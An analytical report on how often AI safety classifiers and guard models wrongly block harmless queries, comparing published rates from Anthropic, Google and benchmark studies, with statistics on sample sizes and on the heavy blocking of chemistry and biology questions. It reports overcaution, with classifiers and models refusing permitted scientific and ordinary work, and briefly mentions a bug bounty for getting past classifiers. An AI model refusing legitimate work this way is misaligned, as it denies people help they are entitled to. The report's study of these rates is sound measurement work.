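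Referring a user to the authorities by mistake can do serious harm, and so can failing to refer one. After one of OpenAI's referrals, Brazilian authorities held a man for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son, Rijo reports. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received the man's queries without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not that referral was a mistake, an innocent person could be detained in the same way. In a Canadian case, the failure came after the classifier had flagged the right account. OpenAI's systems flagged the user in June 2025, and the company banned the account but decided that it did not meet the threshold for a referral, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026). In February 2026, according to police, the user killed two relatives at the family home in Tumbler Ridge, British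 Columbia, and then six people at a nearby school.

Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has set the threshold wrongly, because precision also depends on prevalence, which the threshold does not control. If most would-be attackers gave up because the classifier kept blocking them, harmful requests would become rarer and precision would fall, even though the classifier would block harmless users as often as before. There is also no natural reason to aim for a precision of 50%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a developer could reach it only by cutting the FPR to about 1 in 105,000, and the classifier might then miss most misuse.

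## What rates have developers measured on real traffic?

Published rates for live traffic are self-reported, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements, because only a developer can run a classifier on all of its own traffic. Anthropic's researchers have published several rates, from about 44% for an early prototype to 0.05% for a system they tested in December 2025. The classifiers improved a great deal over that period, but the researchers also changed the rules, the traffic and what they counted, so few of the figures are directly comparable.

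### From 44% to 0.38 percentage points

Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate they called impractically high. They built it for a bug bounty, a contest that paid outsiders to get past the classifiers, and prioritized stopping attacks over everything else. The prototype's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

They then expanded the list of permitted topics, recalibrated the thresholds and generated more varied training data. With the same weapons rules, the improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, a 25-fold reduction. It also stopped more of a sample of the contest's attacks than the prototype had, so the researchers had not reduced refusals simply by letting more attacks through. However, the contestants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, and might have found others that worked on the improved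 version. The researchers made all the changes together, so the two rates don't show how much of the reduction came from the thresholds and how much from better training.

The well-known figure of 0.38% comes from a third version, which guarded the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and whose rules covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also tried three setups in which a general-purpose Claude model, given only a prompt, acted as the classifier, and all three raised refusals by more.

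Narrowing the rules from all four kinds of weapon to one may explain only part of the difference between the 1.74% and 0.38% figures. The 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model's refusal rate, while the 1.74% may be a total that includes the chat model's own refusals. If the chat model alone refused 1% of conversations, the classifiers with the wider rules added 0.74 percentage points, about twice the increase from the narrower ones.

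Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers may still have blocked some conversations. The researchers calculated a separate margin of error for each system's refusal rate, and most of the refusals in both rates may have come from the chat model. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, for example, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.43 points, which is larger than the rise.

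Both systems faced the same 5,000 conversations, however, so a more sensitive test would look only at conversations where the outcome changed. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, they certainly raised the rate in this sample, and the remaining uncertainty is how well the sample represents other traffic. The 95% interval for 19 added refusals is about 11 to 30, or 0.23% to 0.59% of conversations. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a chat model can refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next.

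The sample also contains no requests from companies that use Claude through its API, so it is narrower than the phrase "production traffic" suggests. The researchers found a more noticeable rise among chemistry questions, but a random sample of all conversations contains too few of these to measure the rise well.

### A month of shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment records a classifier's decisions on live traffic without enforcing them, so a bad threshold doesn't affect users. It also tests the classifier on the questions people really ask, including the odd formatting, long documents and half-finished sentences that test writers tend to leave out. If the developer also stores the classifier's scores, it can later work out how many queries any other threshold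 would have flagged.

A shadow deployment can't show how users react to a block, because the conversation continues after a flag. After a real refusal, some users rephrase the question and others give up, so the enforced system could have a higher or lower flag rate than the shadow one, even with the same users. If another classifier was already blocking answers on the same traffic, it would also have cut short some conversations that the new system would have flagged.

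The choice of month may also affect the measured rate. December includes the end of the university term and the school holidays, and students probably ask fewer questions about chemistry and biology in the last week of the year than in October. The effect could be small, but one month of data isn't enough to measure it.

Anthropic's announcement reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" after a month of deployment, and calls this an 87% drop from the original system. The 0.05% is actually the share of all queries that were flagged, and no user was refused because of those flags. Describing the queries as "harmless" matters little if misuse is rare, but the 87% figure is a bigger problem.

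### Where the 87% comes from

The 87% is the difference between 0.38 and 0.05 as a share of 0.38. The two measurements differ in almost every respect.

| | Sharma and colleagues, 0.38 points | Cunningham and colleagues, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of live traffic |
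| Unit | Conversation | Query |
| What counts | Refusals beyond those of the unguarded model | Every flag |

These differences skew the comparison in both directions. Counting queries instead of conversations lowers the newer system's rate, while covering more weapons and counting every flag raise it. Counting every flag has this effect because a request that the chat model would have refused anyway adds to the 0.05% figure but not to the 0.38 figure.

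Cunningham and colleagues also report that an earlier-generation system with separate input and output classifiers flagged 0.073% of production queries, far below 0.38%. All four systems listed in the paper have rules on the full range of weapons.

| System | Guarded model | Production queries refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation: separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 730 |
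| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The final system refuses 32% fewer queries than the earlier generation in the same table, compared with the headline reduction of 87%. If 0.38% and 0.073% were in the same unit, 93% of the headline reduction would have happened before the researchers introduced any of the new designs.

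The change of unit alone could explain that gap. If conversations averaged five exchanges, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.076% of exchanges, almost exactly the rate of the earlier-generation system.

A figure that Anthropic's announcement doesn't use still provides good evidence of a large improvement. The 1.74% from early 2025 is for a system with rules on all four kinds of weapon, so its scope is similar to that of the systems in the table. If that figure is also per conversation, five exchanges per conversation would make it about 0.35% per exchange. The earlier-generation system's 0.073% is almost five times lower, and the final system's 0.05% is seven times lower. The comparison is imperfect because the 1.74% may include the chat model's refusals and the guarded models differ. But a sevenfold reduction is about 86%, so the headline's 87% may be roughly right for the progress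 since early 2025, although the two numbers behind it can't establish that.

The table also shows that the final system refuses more queries than the two intermediate systems before it, by 32% and 39%, so either of those would have been better for harmless users. But the final system needs about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage system without a probe, and attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often.

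Opus and Sonnet differ in price and attract different work, so if the researchers measured each system on traffic to the model it guarded, some of the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% could come from differences in users. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model should make little difference to their comparison of the earlier generation with the exchange classifier, because the classifiers mostly determine how well a system resists attack. This argument is reasonable for robustness but doesn't apply to flag rates, which depend on what people ask.

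### How many queries it takes to measure a rare flag

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 contains 2.5 flags on average. About one such sample in twelve would contain no flags, and about one in nine would contain five or more, for a measured rate of at least 0.1%. Two teams could therefore test the same classifier on samples of this size and measure very different rates by chance.

The sample size for a given precision follows from a standard formula. If p is the flag rate and ε is the largest relative error the developer will accept, a 95% interval needs about

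n = (1.96 / ε)² × (1 − p) / p

queries. For an error of 20% either way, the first factor is about 96. The developer therefore has to collect about 96 flags, however rare they are, and the rarer they are the more queries that takes.

| Flag rate | Expected flags in 5,000 | Sample for ±20% | Sample for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74% | 87 | 5,400 | 22,000 |
| 0.38% | 19 | 25,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.073% | 3.7 | 131,000 | 526,000 |
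| 0.05% | 2.5 | 192,000 | 768,000 |

A sample of 5,000 queries was nearly large enough for the 1.74% system but five times too small for the 0.38% one. It would be almost useless for a system at 0.05%, because even zero flags in 5,000 queries is consistent with any true rate up to about 0.06%. As classifiers improve, developers need larger samples to detect further improvement, which is a good reason to use a shadow deployment instead of assembling and replaying a sample.

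Comparing two good systems takes even more data. A researcher would need about 340,000 queries for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.036% and 0.050%. Running both systems on the same queries would reduce that number, because the researcher could ignore every query on which the systems agree.

All these figures assume independent flags, but flags often cluster within conversations. If every flagged conversation contained four flags, 96 flags would come from 24 conversations, and estimating a 0.05% rate to within 20% of its value would take about 770,000 queries instead of 192,000.

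A month of traffic on a popular model is far more than this. A system that flags 0.05% of queries would produce 500 flags in a million queries, with a random error of about 9% either way before allowing for clustering. So chance is probably a minor source of error in Anthropic's shadow deployment. The mix of traffic and the unknown number of correct flags matter more, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

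### Google's tests on harmless prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports actual false-positive rates, because it used prompts with known labels. The classifiers are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most are probes, but the researchers also prompted three Gemini models to do the same task for comparison.

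The researchers measured the false positive rate on four sets of harmless prompts. The first contains ordinary short coding prompts, some from user traffic with personal information removed. The second contains legitimate security questions, written or selected by cybersecurity experts, that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The third contains synthetic conversations that discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious. The fourth contains coding prompts padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

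| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the researchers selected | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 0.2% |

The selected probe flagged security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged them about fifty times as often. The overall false positive rate on live traffic would therefore depend on how many users work in security, and would be a poor estimate of the rate they face. If 1% of harmless prompts were security questions and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the probe's average false positive rate would be 0.76%, but the rate for security workers would be 6.7%.

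The rate for ordinary coding prompts is more reliable than the rates for the security sets, which are much smaller. The coding set has about 33,000 items, so 0.7% means roughly 230 flags, with a random error of about 13% of that count either way. Nearly all the published percentages for security questions are multiples of 1/149, and those for security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests sets of 149 and 61 items. If so, the probe flagged 10 of 149 questions and 7 of 61 conversations, and the 95% intervals for those rates run from about 4% to 12% and from about 6% to 22%. The ranking of the classifiers on security conversations could easily change with a larger set.

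One probe design flagged 1.1% of ordinary coding prompts but 82% of very long ones. It adds up the highest scores that any token receives, so a longer text gives it more chances to find a high score. It would have seemed acceptable in tests on short prompts alone, but would then have blocked most users who submitted a large codebase. Agents accumulate long contexts as they work, so a false positive rate measured on short chats may be a poor guide to how often a classifier interrupts them.

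The rates also depend on how the researchers weighted errors when they picked thresholds. In an alternative version that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, a probe of the same design as the selected one flagged only 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts and 2.0% of security questions, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, up from 8.6%.

Google's 0.7% and Anthropic's 0.05% aren't directly comparable. Requests for help with a cyberattack resemble everyday programming much more closely than requests for help with a chemical weapon resemble everyday chat, and the ordinary prompts in Google's test were all about code. The 0.7% is also the rate for a probe alone. Kramár and colleagues got better results by passing the roughly 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was inconclusive to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They summarise that combination with a single score that mixes false positives and missed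 attacks, so readers can't recover the FPR from it.

Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products, but the paper doesn't report how often they flag traffic there. Anthropic's papers do report live flag rates, but without labels for which traffic was harmful. Neither company's results are therefore enough to calculate the FPR on live traffic or how it varies between groups of users.

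### Why recall and precision are not enough

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A lightweight filter picks out sensitive topics, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only that traffic. For biology, the filter checks only whether the content is about biology, so the share of traffic it picks out measures how often people discuss the subject. Even a perfect filter would send every homework question about cells to the classifier, but those questions would not necessarily be blocked.

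Developers often describe such monitors by their recall, which is another name for the TPR, and their precision on a test set. Recall concerns only harmful items, so it contains no information about harmless users. Precision does involve false positives, but a reader needs the test set's share of harmful items to convert it into an FPR. With recall t, precision P and a harmful share π in the test set, the conversion is

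FPR = t × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a precision of 80%. Its false positive rate is 22.5% if half the test items are harmful, 2.5% if a tenth are, and about 0.23% if one in a hundred is. The same published recall and precision can therefore describe a monitor that would make a chatbot unusable or one that most users would seldom notice. A change in either number from one model to the next may also come from a new test set.

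The conversion also gives the FPR only for the harmless items in the test. Developers often fill such sets with difficult cases, because easy ones don't help them find mistakes. In Google's tests, the FPR was at least ten times as high on difficult prompts as on ordinary ones, so an FPR from difficult cases could greatly overstate wrongful blocks on live traffic.

### Fable 5's session rate and the 85% reduction

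At launch, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This is an upper limit on an average, with no breakdown by subject. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* compares the figure with users' experience and concludes that things went differently in practice. Its main example is the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. His experience is credible and consistent with the figure. Among a million sessions, 5% is 50,000, and under rules that blocked almost all biology, many of those would belong to people like him. Testing the figure would require a random sample of sessions, and Anthropic would have to publish a rate for scientists to show whether the figure fairly described their experience.

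Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology rules in August 2026 and says the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products during testing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* and Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) both report this figure, but they don't confirm each other because both rely on Anthropic's claim.

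The 85% figure is a relative reduction, given without a starting rate. Its effect on the share of sessions with a fallback depends on how many of those sessions involved biology. If 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards and half of those did so only because of biology, the share would fall to about 2.9%. If only a fifth did so because of biology, it would fall to about 4.2%, and most users would see little change.

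If the test counted queries and used a typical mix of biology questions, an 85% reduction from the near-total block at launch would leave roughly 15% of biology questions blocked, about 300 times the flag rate in the shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5. Most of the remaining blocks probably fall on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic still restricts on purpose. A student who asks about symptoms or cell division might now see almost no blocks, while a drug designer might notice no improvement.

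## How well do over-refusal benchmarks predict live rates?

Researchers outside the AI companies can't sample live traffic, so they measure over-refusal with benchmarks, which are public sets of mostly harmless prompts. Benchmark scores are poor estimates of live rates. Sets of borderline prompts give rates that are far too high, and small sets can't detect rates as low as developers report. Logs of real chats give closer estimates, but in the most direct comparison available, the rate on a public log was still up to about three times the live rate.

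### How researchers build the test sets

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the 250 safe questions in *XSTest* by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Every question shares vocabulary with a dangerous question. Some use a violent verb with a harmless object, such as killing weeds, while others ask about crimes in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers added 200 unsafe questions to catch models that answer everything. They read all the answers themselves and counted full and partial refusals separately.

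Later studies have automated the reading. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to identify refusals among the 250 answers. It counts an answer as a non-refusal when WildGuard's output has no readable verdict, which can make the rate too low. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, required two judge models to agree on every refusal and compared their verdicts with a human reader's on 100 answers, most of them chosen to be difficult. The verdicts differed on eight answers, seven of which the reader classed as full answers and the judges classed as refusals or partial answers. Errors like these hardly affect a refusal rate of 40%, but they could easily outnumber the real refusals at a rate of 0.1%.

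OR-Bench (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 borderline prompts on ten sensitive topics, written by a language model. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for a lack of variety and quality control, and introduces a set built with a more elaborate procedure. One model writes a prompt that looks harmful, and a second judges whether it is. A pool of other models then tries to answer it. The procedure keeps the prompt only if at least one model in the pool refuses and a final check confirms that the prompt is harmless.

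| Set | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged them harmless | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Researchers | Researchers | 12.1% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Language model | Automated pipeline | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | Language models | Language models, plus people for a test set of 1,100 | 40.5% |
| WildChat | 3.2 million | ChatGPT users | Nobody | – |

The refusal rates in the table come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran the same models on each set of harmless prompts. The models refused 6.2% of one set and 40.5% of another, so a refusal rate means little without the name of the benchmark.

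### Why borderline prompts overstate the average

FalseReject's high refusal rate is partly a result of how it selected prompts. Suppose five models each refuse one harmless prompt in 1,000, independently of one another. Of 100,000 harmless prompts, about 500 would draw at least one refusal. A benchmark made of those 500 would give the five models an average refusal rate of 20%, or 200 times their true rate. Their average can't be below 20%, however rarely they refuse, because every prompt has at least one refusal. Models not used to select the prompts can have lower refusal rates. DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5% of the FalseReject test set, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered less than half.

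Borderline prompts also differ from plain harmless ones in a model's internal signals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of three open models, using 100 malicious prompts and 100 plain harmless ones. The classifiers separated those two groups well, but they mostly classified 100 borderline prompts from OR-Bench as malicious. A classifier that uses such signals could therefore do badly on OR-Bench and still make few mistakes on everyday questions.

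*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured both kinds of prompt on one system, an open chat model called LLaDA with an added detector for disguised attacks. It refused 15.56% of XSTest prompts but only 0.74% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and coding. As with Google's security questions, the live rate depends on how often users send each kind:

average rate = s × h + (1 − s) × e

Here s is the share of harmless traffic that is borderline, h is the refusal rate on borderline prompts, and e is the refusal rate on ordinary ones. XSTest measures h but not s. If 1% of harmless queries resembled XSTest, this system would refuse about 0.89% of all harmless queries, and its refusal rate on XSTest would be 17 times as high.

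Recent models refuse very little on the older benchmarks. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 5,914 harmless prompts pooled from public suites and found the older suites close to saturated. Developers may have fixed over-refusal, or the models may have learned these particular prompts, which have been public for years.

Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of the most difficult OR-Bench prompts, and Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4%. The classifier therefore caused about three-quarters of these failures. If live traffic looked like OR-Bench-Hard, someone who sent 20 queries would have a 98% chance of at least one classifier block.

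### What zero flags in 250 prompts can prove

Suppose a classifier flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. If its true false-positive rate on prompts of this kind is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. A conventional upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

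p ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate for such prompts at about 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, a user who sends 200 harmless queries a month would have a 91% chance of at least one block. The classifier's live rate is probably much lower, since XSTest's prompts are harder than most traffic, but a perfect score can't show how much lower. To rule out a live rate above 0.05%, a researcher would need about 6,000 prompts that resemble live traffic, with none flagged.

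Many published rates rest on small samples. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.42% for its classifier, based on one flag in 238 harmless prompts. The 95% interval is about 0.01% to 2.3%. The sample is large enough to show that the classifier beats an untrained baseline, which flagged 85 of the same prompts. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a detector for attacks spread over several messages and reports no false positives in 60 conversations that each contain one suspicious message. The paper cites this as confirmation that isolated suspicious phrases don't trigger blocks, but 60 conversations rule out only false-positive rates above 5%.

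Running the same prompts several times doesn't make up for having few prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology research prompts, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of its harmless tier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each rate comes from 60 answers, five to each of 12 prompts. The published interval for Sonnet 4.6, 30% to 54%, was calculated as if all 60 answers were independent. If the model always gave the same verdict on the same prompt, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the interval would be about 15% to 72%.

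Repeated runs show how often a model changes its verdict on the same prompt. When Jordan resubmitted refused prompts four times each, 399 combinations of model and prompt produced both refusals and non-refusals. A model's score on a single benchmark run can therefore be slightly too high or too low by chance.

### Logs of real conversations

WildChat, a research collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations, avoids the selection problem because its prompts come from real users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) puts the public release at 3.2 million queries, 1.4 million of them in English. That is large enough to measure low rates, but nobody has fully sorted the queries into harmless and harmful. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that the collection mixes real attacks on chatbots with harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. Running a classifier on WildChat therefore gives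 a flag rate but not a false positive rate, as it does on live traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat to set thresholds, then measured flag rates on Claude's traffic. Their paper therefore allows a comparison between WildChat and live traffic, although they didn't set the thresholds for all four systems the same way.

| System | What they set to flag 0.1% of WildChat | Rate on live traffic | WildChat rate ÷ live rate |
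|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | The classifiers | 0.073% | 1.4 |
| Single exchange classifier | The classifier | 0.038% | 2.6 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | The second stage, used alone | 0.036% | At most 2.8 |
| Final system with a probe | Not stated | 0.050% | Unknown |

The exchange classifier gives the cleanest comparison because it is a single classifier with a single target. It flagged 0.1% of WildChat and 0.038% of live queries. In the two-stage system, the first stage clears some exchanges that the second would have flagged, so the whole system may have flagged less than 0.1% of WildChat. The ratio of its WildChat rate to its live rate is therefore at most 2.8. For the final system, dividing 0.1% by 0.05% would give a factor of two, but that assumes a setting that Cunningham and colleagues don't report.

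On this evidence, WildChat overstated the rate on Claude's traffic, but by a much smaller factor than borderline prompts would. Some of the flags on WildChat may have been correct, if it contains more misuse than Claude's traffic. If the 0.1% is a share of conversations and the live rates are shares of queries, conversations of two or three exchanges could also explain most of the difference.

WildChat was less useful for ranking systems. The first two systems both had a target of 0.1%, yet one flagged almost twice as many live queries as the other. They guarded different models, so their users may have asked different questions. Alternatively, the researchers may have set the input and output classifiers to 0.1% separately. Together, the two classifiers could then have flagged up to 0.2% of WildChat, the ratio would be as high as 2.7, and the difference between the systems would nearly disappear.

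The measured rate also depends on which public log is used. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of chatbot conversations. Karne filtered both logs the same way, but 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages. In addition, 28% of the LMSYS messages contained markers for removed personal information. The two logs therefore differ about as much as WildChat differs from Claude's traffic. If Anthropic's classifiers behaved like these monitors, a rate measured on LMSYS-Chat-1M would have overstated the live rate even more than one measured on WildChat.

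Thresholds set on synthetic conversations are even less reliable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set several detectors to catch 90% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark, then ran them on about 1,000 real conversations screened for unsafe keywords. Two detectors flagged none. A third flagged 11.6%, or 20.0% with a threshold set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. All of them had met the same target on synthetic data, so meeting it did not predict how many real conversations a detector would flag.

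### How guard classifiers do in outside tests

Several companies and institutes publish downloadable safety classifiers, often called guard models, which outside researchers can test directly. Their false-positive rates vary widely depending on which harmless text is used in the test.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) placed a guard model with 8 billion parameters in front of a chat model. The combination failed to answer 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts and 26% of a separate set of 100 harmless prompts. The chat model alone refused 8% of the 100, so the guard was responsible for at least 18 of the 26 percentage points. A system that flagged 35% of prompts like those in OR-Bench could still have a live rate of 0.05% if one query in 700 were of that kind and it flagged no others.

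False positive rates on ordinary text can be hundreds of times lower than on over-refusal benchmarks. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested its own probe on five datasets of ordinary text, including school mathematics, coding tasks and general instructions. On one model, the probe flagged an average of 0.08% of queries and 0.01% of answers. The report cautions that the datasets were not fully checked for unsafe content, so the true rates may be slightly lower. A classifier's live rate is likely to be higher than on these datasets, because users also ask about medicines, crime and politics.

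Certain words account for many of the false positives. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that a model will read. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports several guards' results on it by number of trigger words. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 3.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and from zero to 2.7% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's rise from 2 flags to 12 is probably real, while Qwen3Guard's rise from none to 4 could be chance. The paper's own guard flagged nothing, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 2.7% in any one group.

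A guard can do well on one test and badly on another. Google's ShieldGemma had no false positives on NotInject, but *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, found that the ShieldGemma models had a much higher false positive rate than false negative rate. NotInject covers only one kind of misleading cue, and ShieldGemma may be insensitive to it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, trained on other data, flagged 12 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (4.8%), and concludes that the guard has no tendency to over-refuse. That is reasonable for questions about "killing" a computer process, but XSTest does not cover inputs such as long documents or program code.

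Tests also overstate a detector's accuracy when its training and test data come from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items. Fomin first used the usual method, mixing the datasets and setting some items aside for testing, and a detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested the detector on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

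This seems to be because a detector can learn to recognise the dataset. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for these tests, and eleven of the resulting 17 contained only attacks or only harmless text. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning that text formatted like office email is safe. That doesn't help with harmless requests in unfamiliar formats, and live traffic contains many formats that no training set includes. Accuracy barely fell on some plain harmless datasets, so the hidden errors are mostly on other material.

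### Comparing versions and finding new failures

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing two versions of a system on identical prompts. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts with its original system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation) and 14% without it. This comparison shows that the system prompt caused many of the refusals, even if the test prompts don't resemble live traffic. Meta removed the system prompt after this and other criticism.

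Detecting smaller differences requires more prompts. The detector in *Beyond the Prompt* raised LLaDA's refusal rate on XSTest from 12.22% to 15.56%. The published rates suggest that the test used 180 prompts, in which case the increase is six refusals.

Results by prompt type can also reveal a fault that is not visible in the average. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts in 2023, but 13 of those 16 prompts were about the private details of fictional characters. A developer could fix that fault without changing how the model responds to other prompts.

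A benchmark contains only the types of prompt that its designers thought of. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) studied how models choose between a sure option and a gamble, but excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because so many of the harmless questions triggered refusals. On one task, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the questions. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered the safety filter, but they couldn't confirm this because the filter returned a refusal code without a reason. None of XSTest's ten prompt types would have revealed this fault.

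Outside researchers can show that a type of harmless prompt triggers a classifier, but they need the developer's data to learn how often people send such prompts and whether the blocks affect a few users or many. Anthropic, for example, could look for the same pattern in its own traffic and count the users affected.

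## Why are biology and chemistry questions blocked more often?

Safety classifiers block biology and chemistry questions more often mainly because harmless work in these fields closely resembles work that the rules forbid. Some of these blocks occur because the classifier misapplies a rule, a mistake that a more capable classifier could avoid. Others occur because developers deliberately wrote broad rules, or because a vaccine researcher and an attacker would word the request the same way.

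### How much higher the rate is in chemistry

The best-controlled evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2025), because they ran their chemical weapons classifiers on several kinds of text.

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions (school and college level) | 1.50% flagged |
| Real chats about chemistry | 3.4% blocked, beyond the 3.6% that the chat model refused |
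| GPQA chemistry questions (graduate level) | 26.05% flagged |

The classifiers flagged the graduate-level questions 17 times as often as the easier ones, although both sets are harmless exam questions. The constitution's published examples suggest why. They permit explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and they forbid purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. A school question clearly belongs with the permitted examples, but a graduate question about how to make or separate a compound falls somewhere between the two lists.

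The researchers used a Claude model to find real WildChat conversations about chemistry, then sampled 1,000 of them. The classifiers nearly doubled the refusal rate in this sample, from 3.6% to 7.0%. That increase comes from only 34 extra blocks, so its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

The 3.4% block rate for chemistry chats is about nine times the 0.38 points for general traffic, but the true ratio could be smaller. Sharma and colleagues call the chemistry chats benign, but their published prompt selected chats only by whether they were about chemistry, so some of the 34 blocks may have been correct. The two figures also come from different chatbots, and a later Anthropic classifier flagged WildChat 2.6 times as often as live Claude traffic. If that ratio applied here, chemistry chats on Claude.ai would be blocked about 1.3% of the time, between three and four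 times the average.

### How an average hides a heavily blocked field

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's harmless queries are about chemistry, and the classifier flags 3.4% of them but only 0.02% of everything else. These shares are invented, apart from the 3.4%. The average rate is

0.01 × 3.4% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.054%

This is close to the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic's researchers later measured on live traffic. The rate for chemistry queries is about 63 times the average and 170 times the rate for other queries. Someone who sends 20 harmless chemistry queries has a 50% chance of being blocked at least once, compared with 0.4% for someone who sends 20 about other topics.

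The average also barely responds when things get worse for chemists. If the classifier flagged twice as many chemistry queries, the average would rise only from 0.054% to 0.088%. A developer who limits the average alone therefore gives small fields little protection. The average does set an upper limit for each field:

highest possible rate in a field = average rate ÷ the field's share of harmless queries

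A classifier that blocks an average of 0.05% of harmless queries could block up to 5% of those in a field that accounts for 1% of harmless queries, and all of those in a field that accounts for 0.05%.

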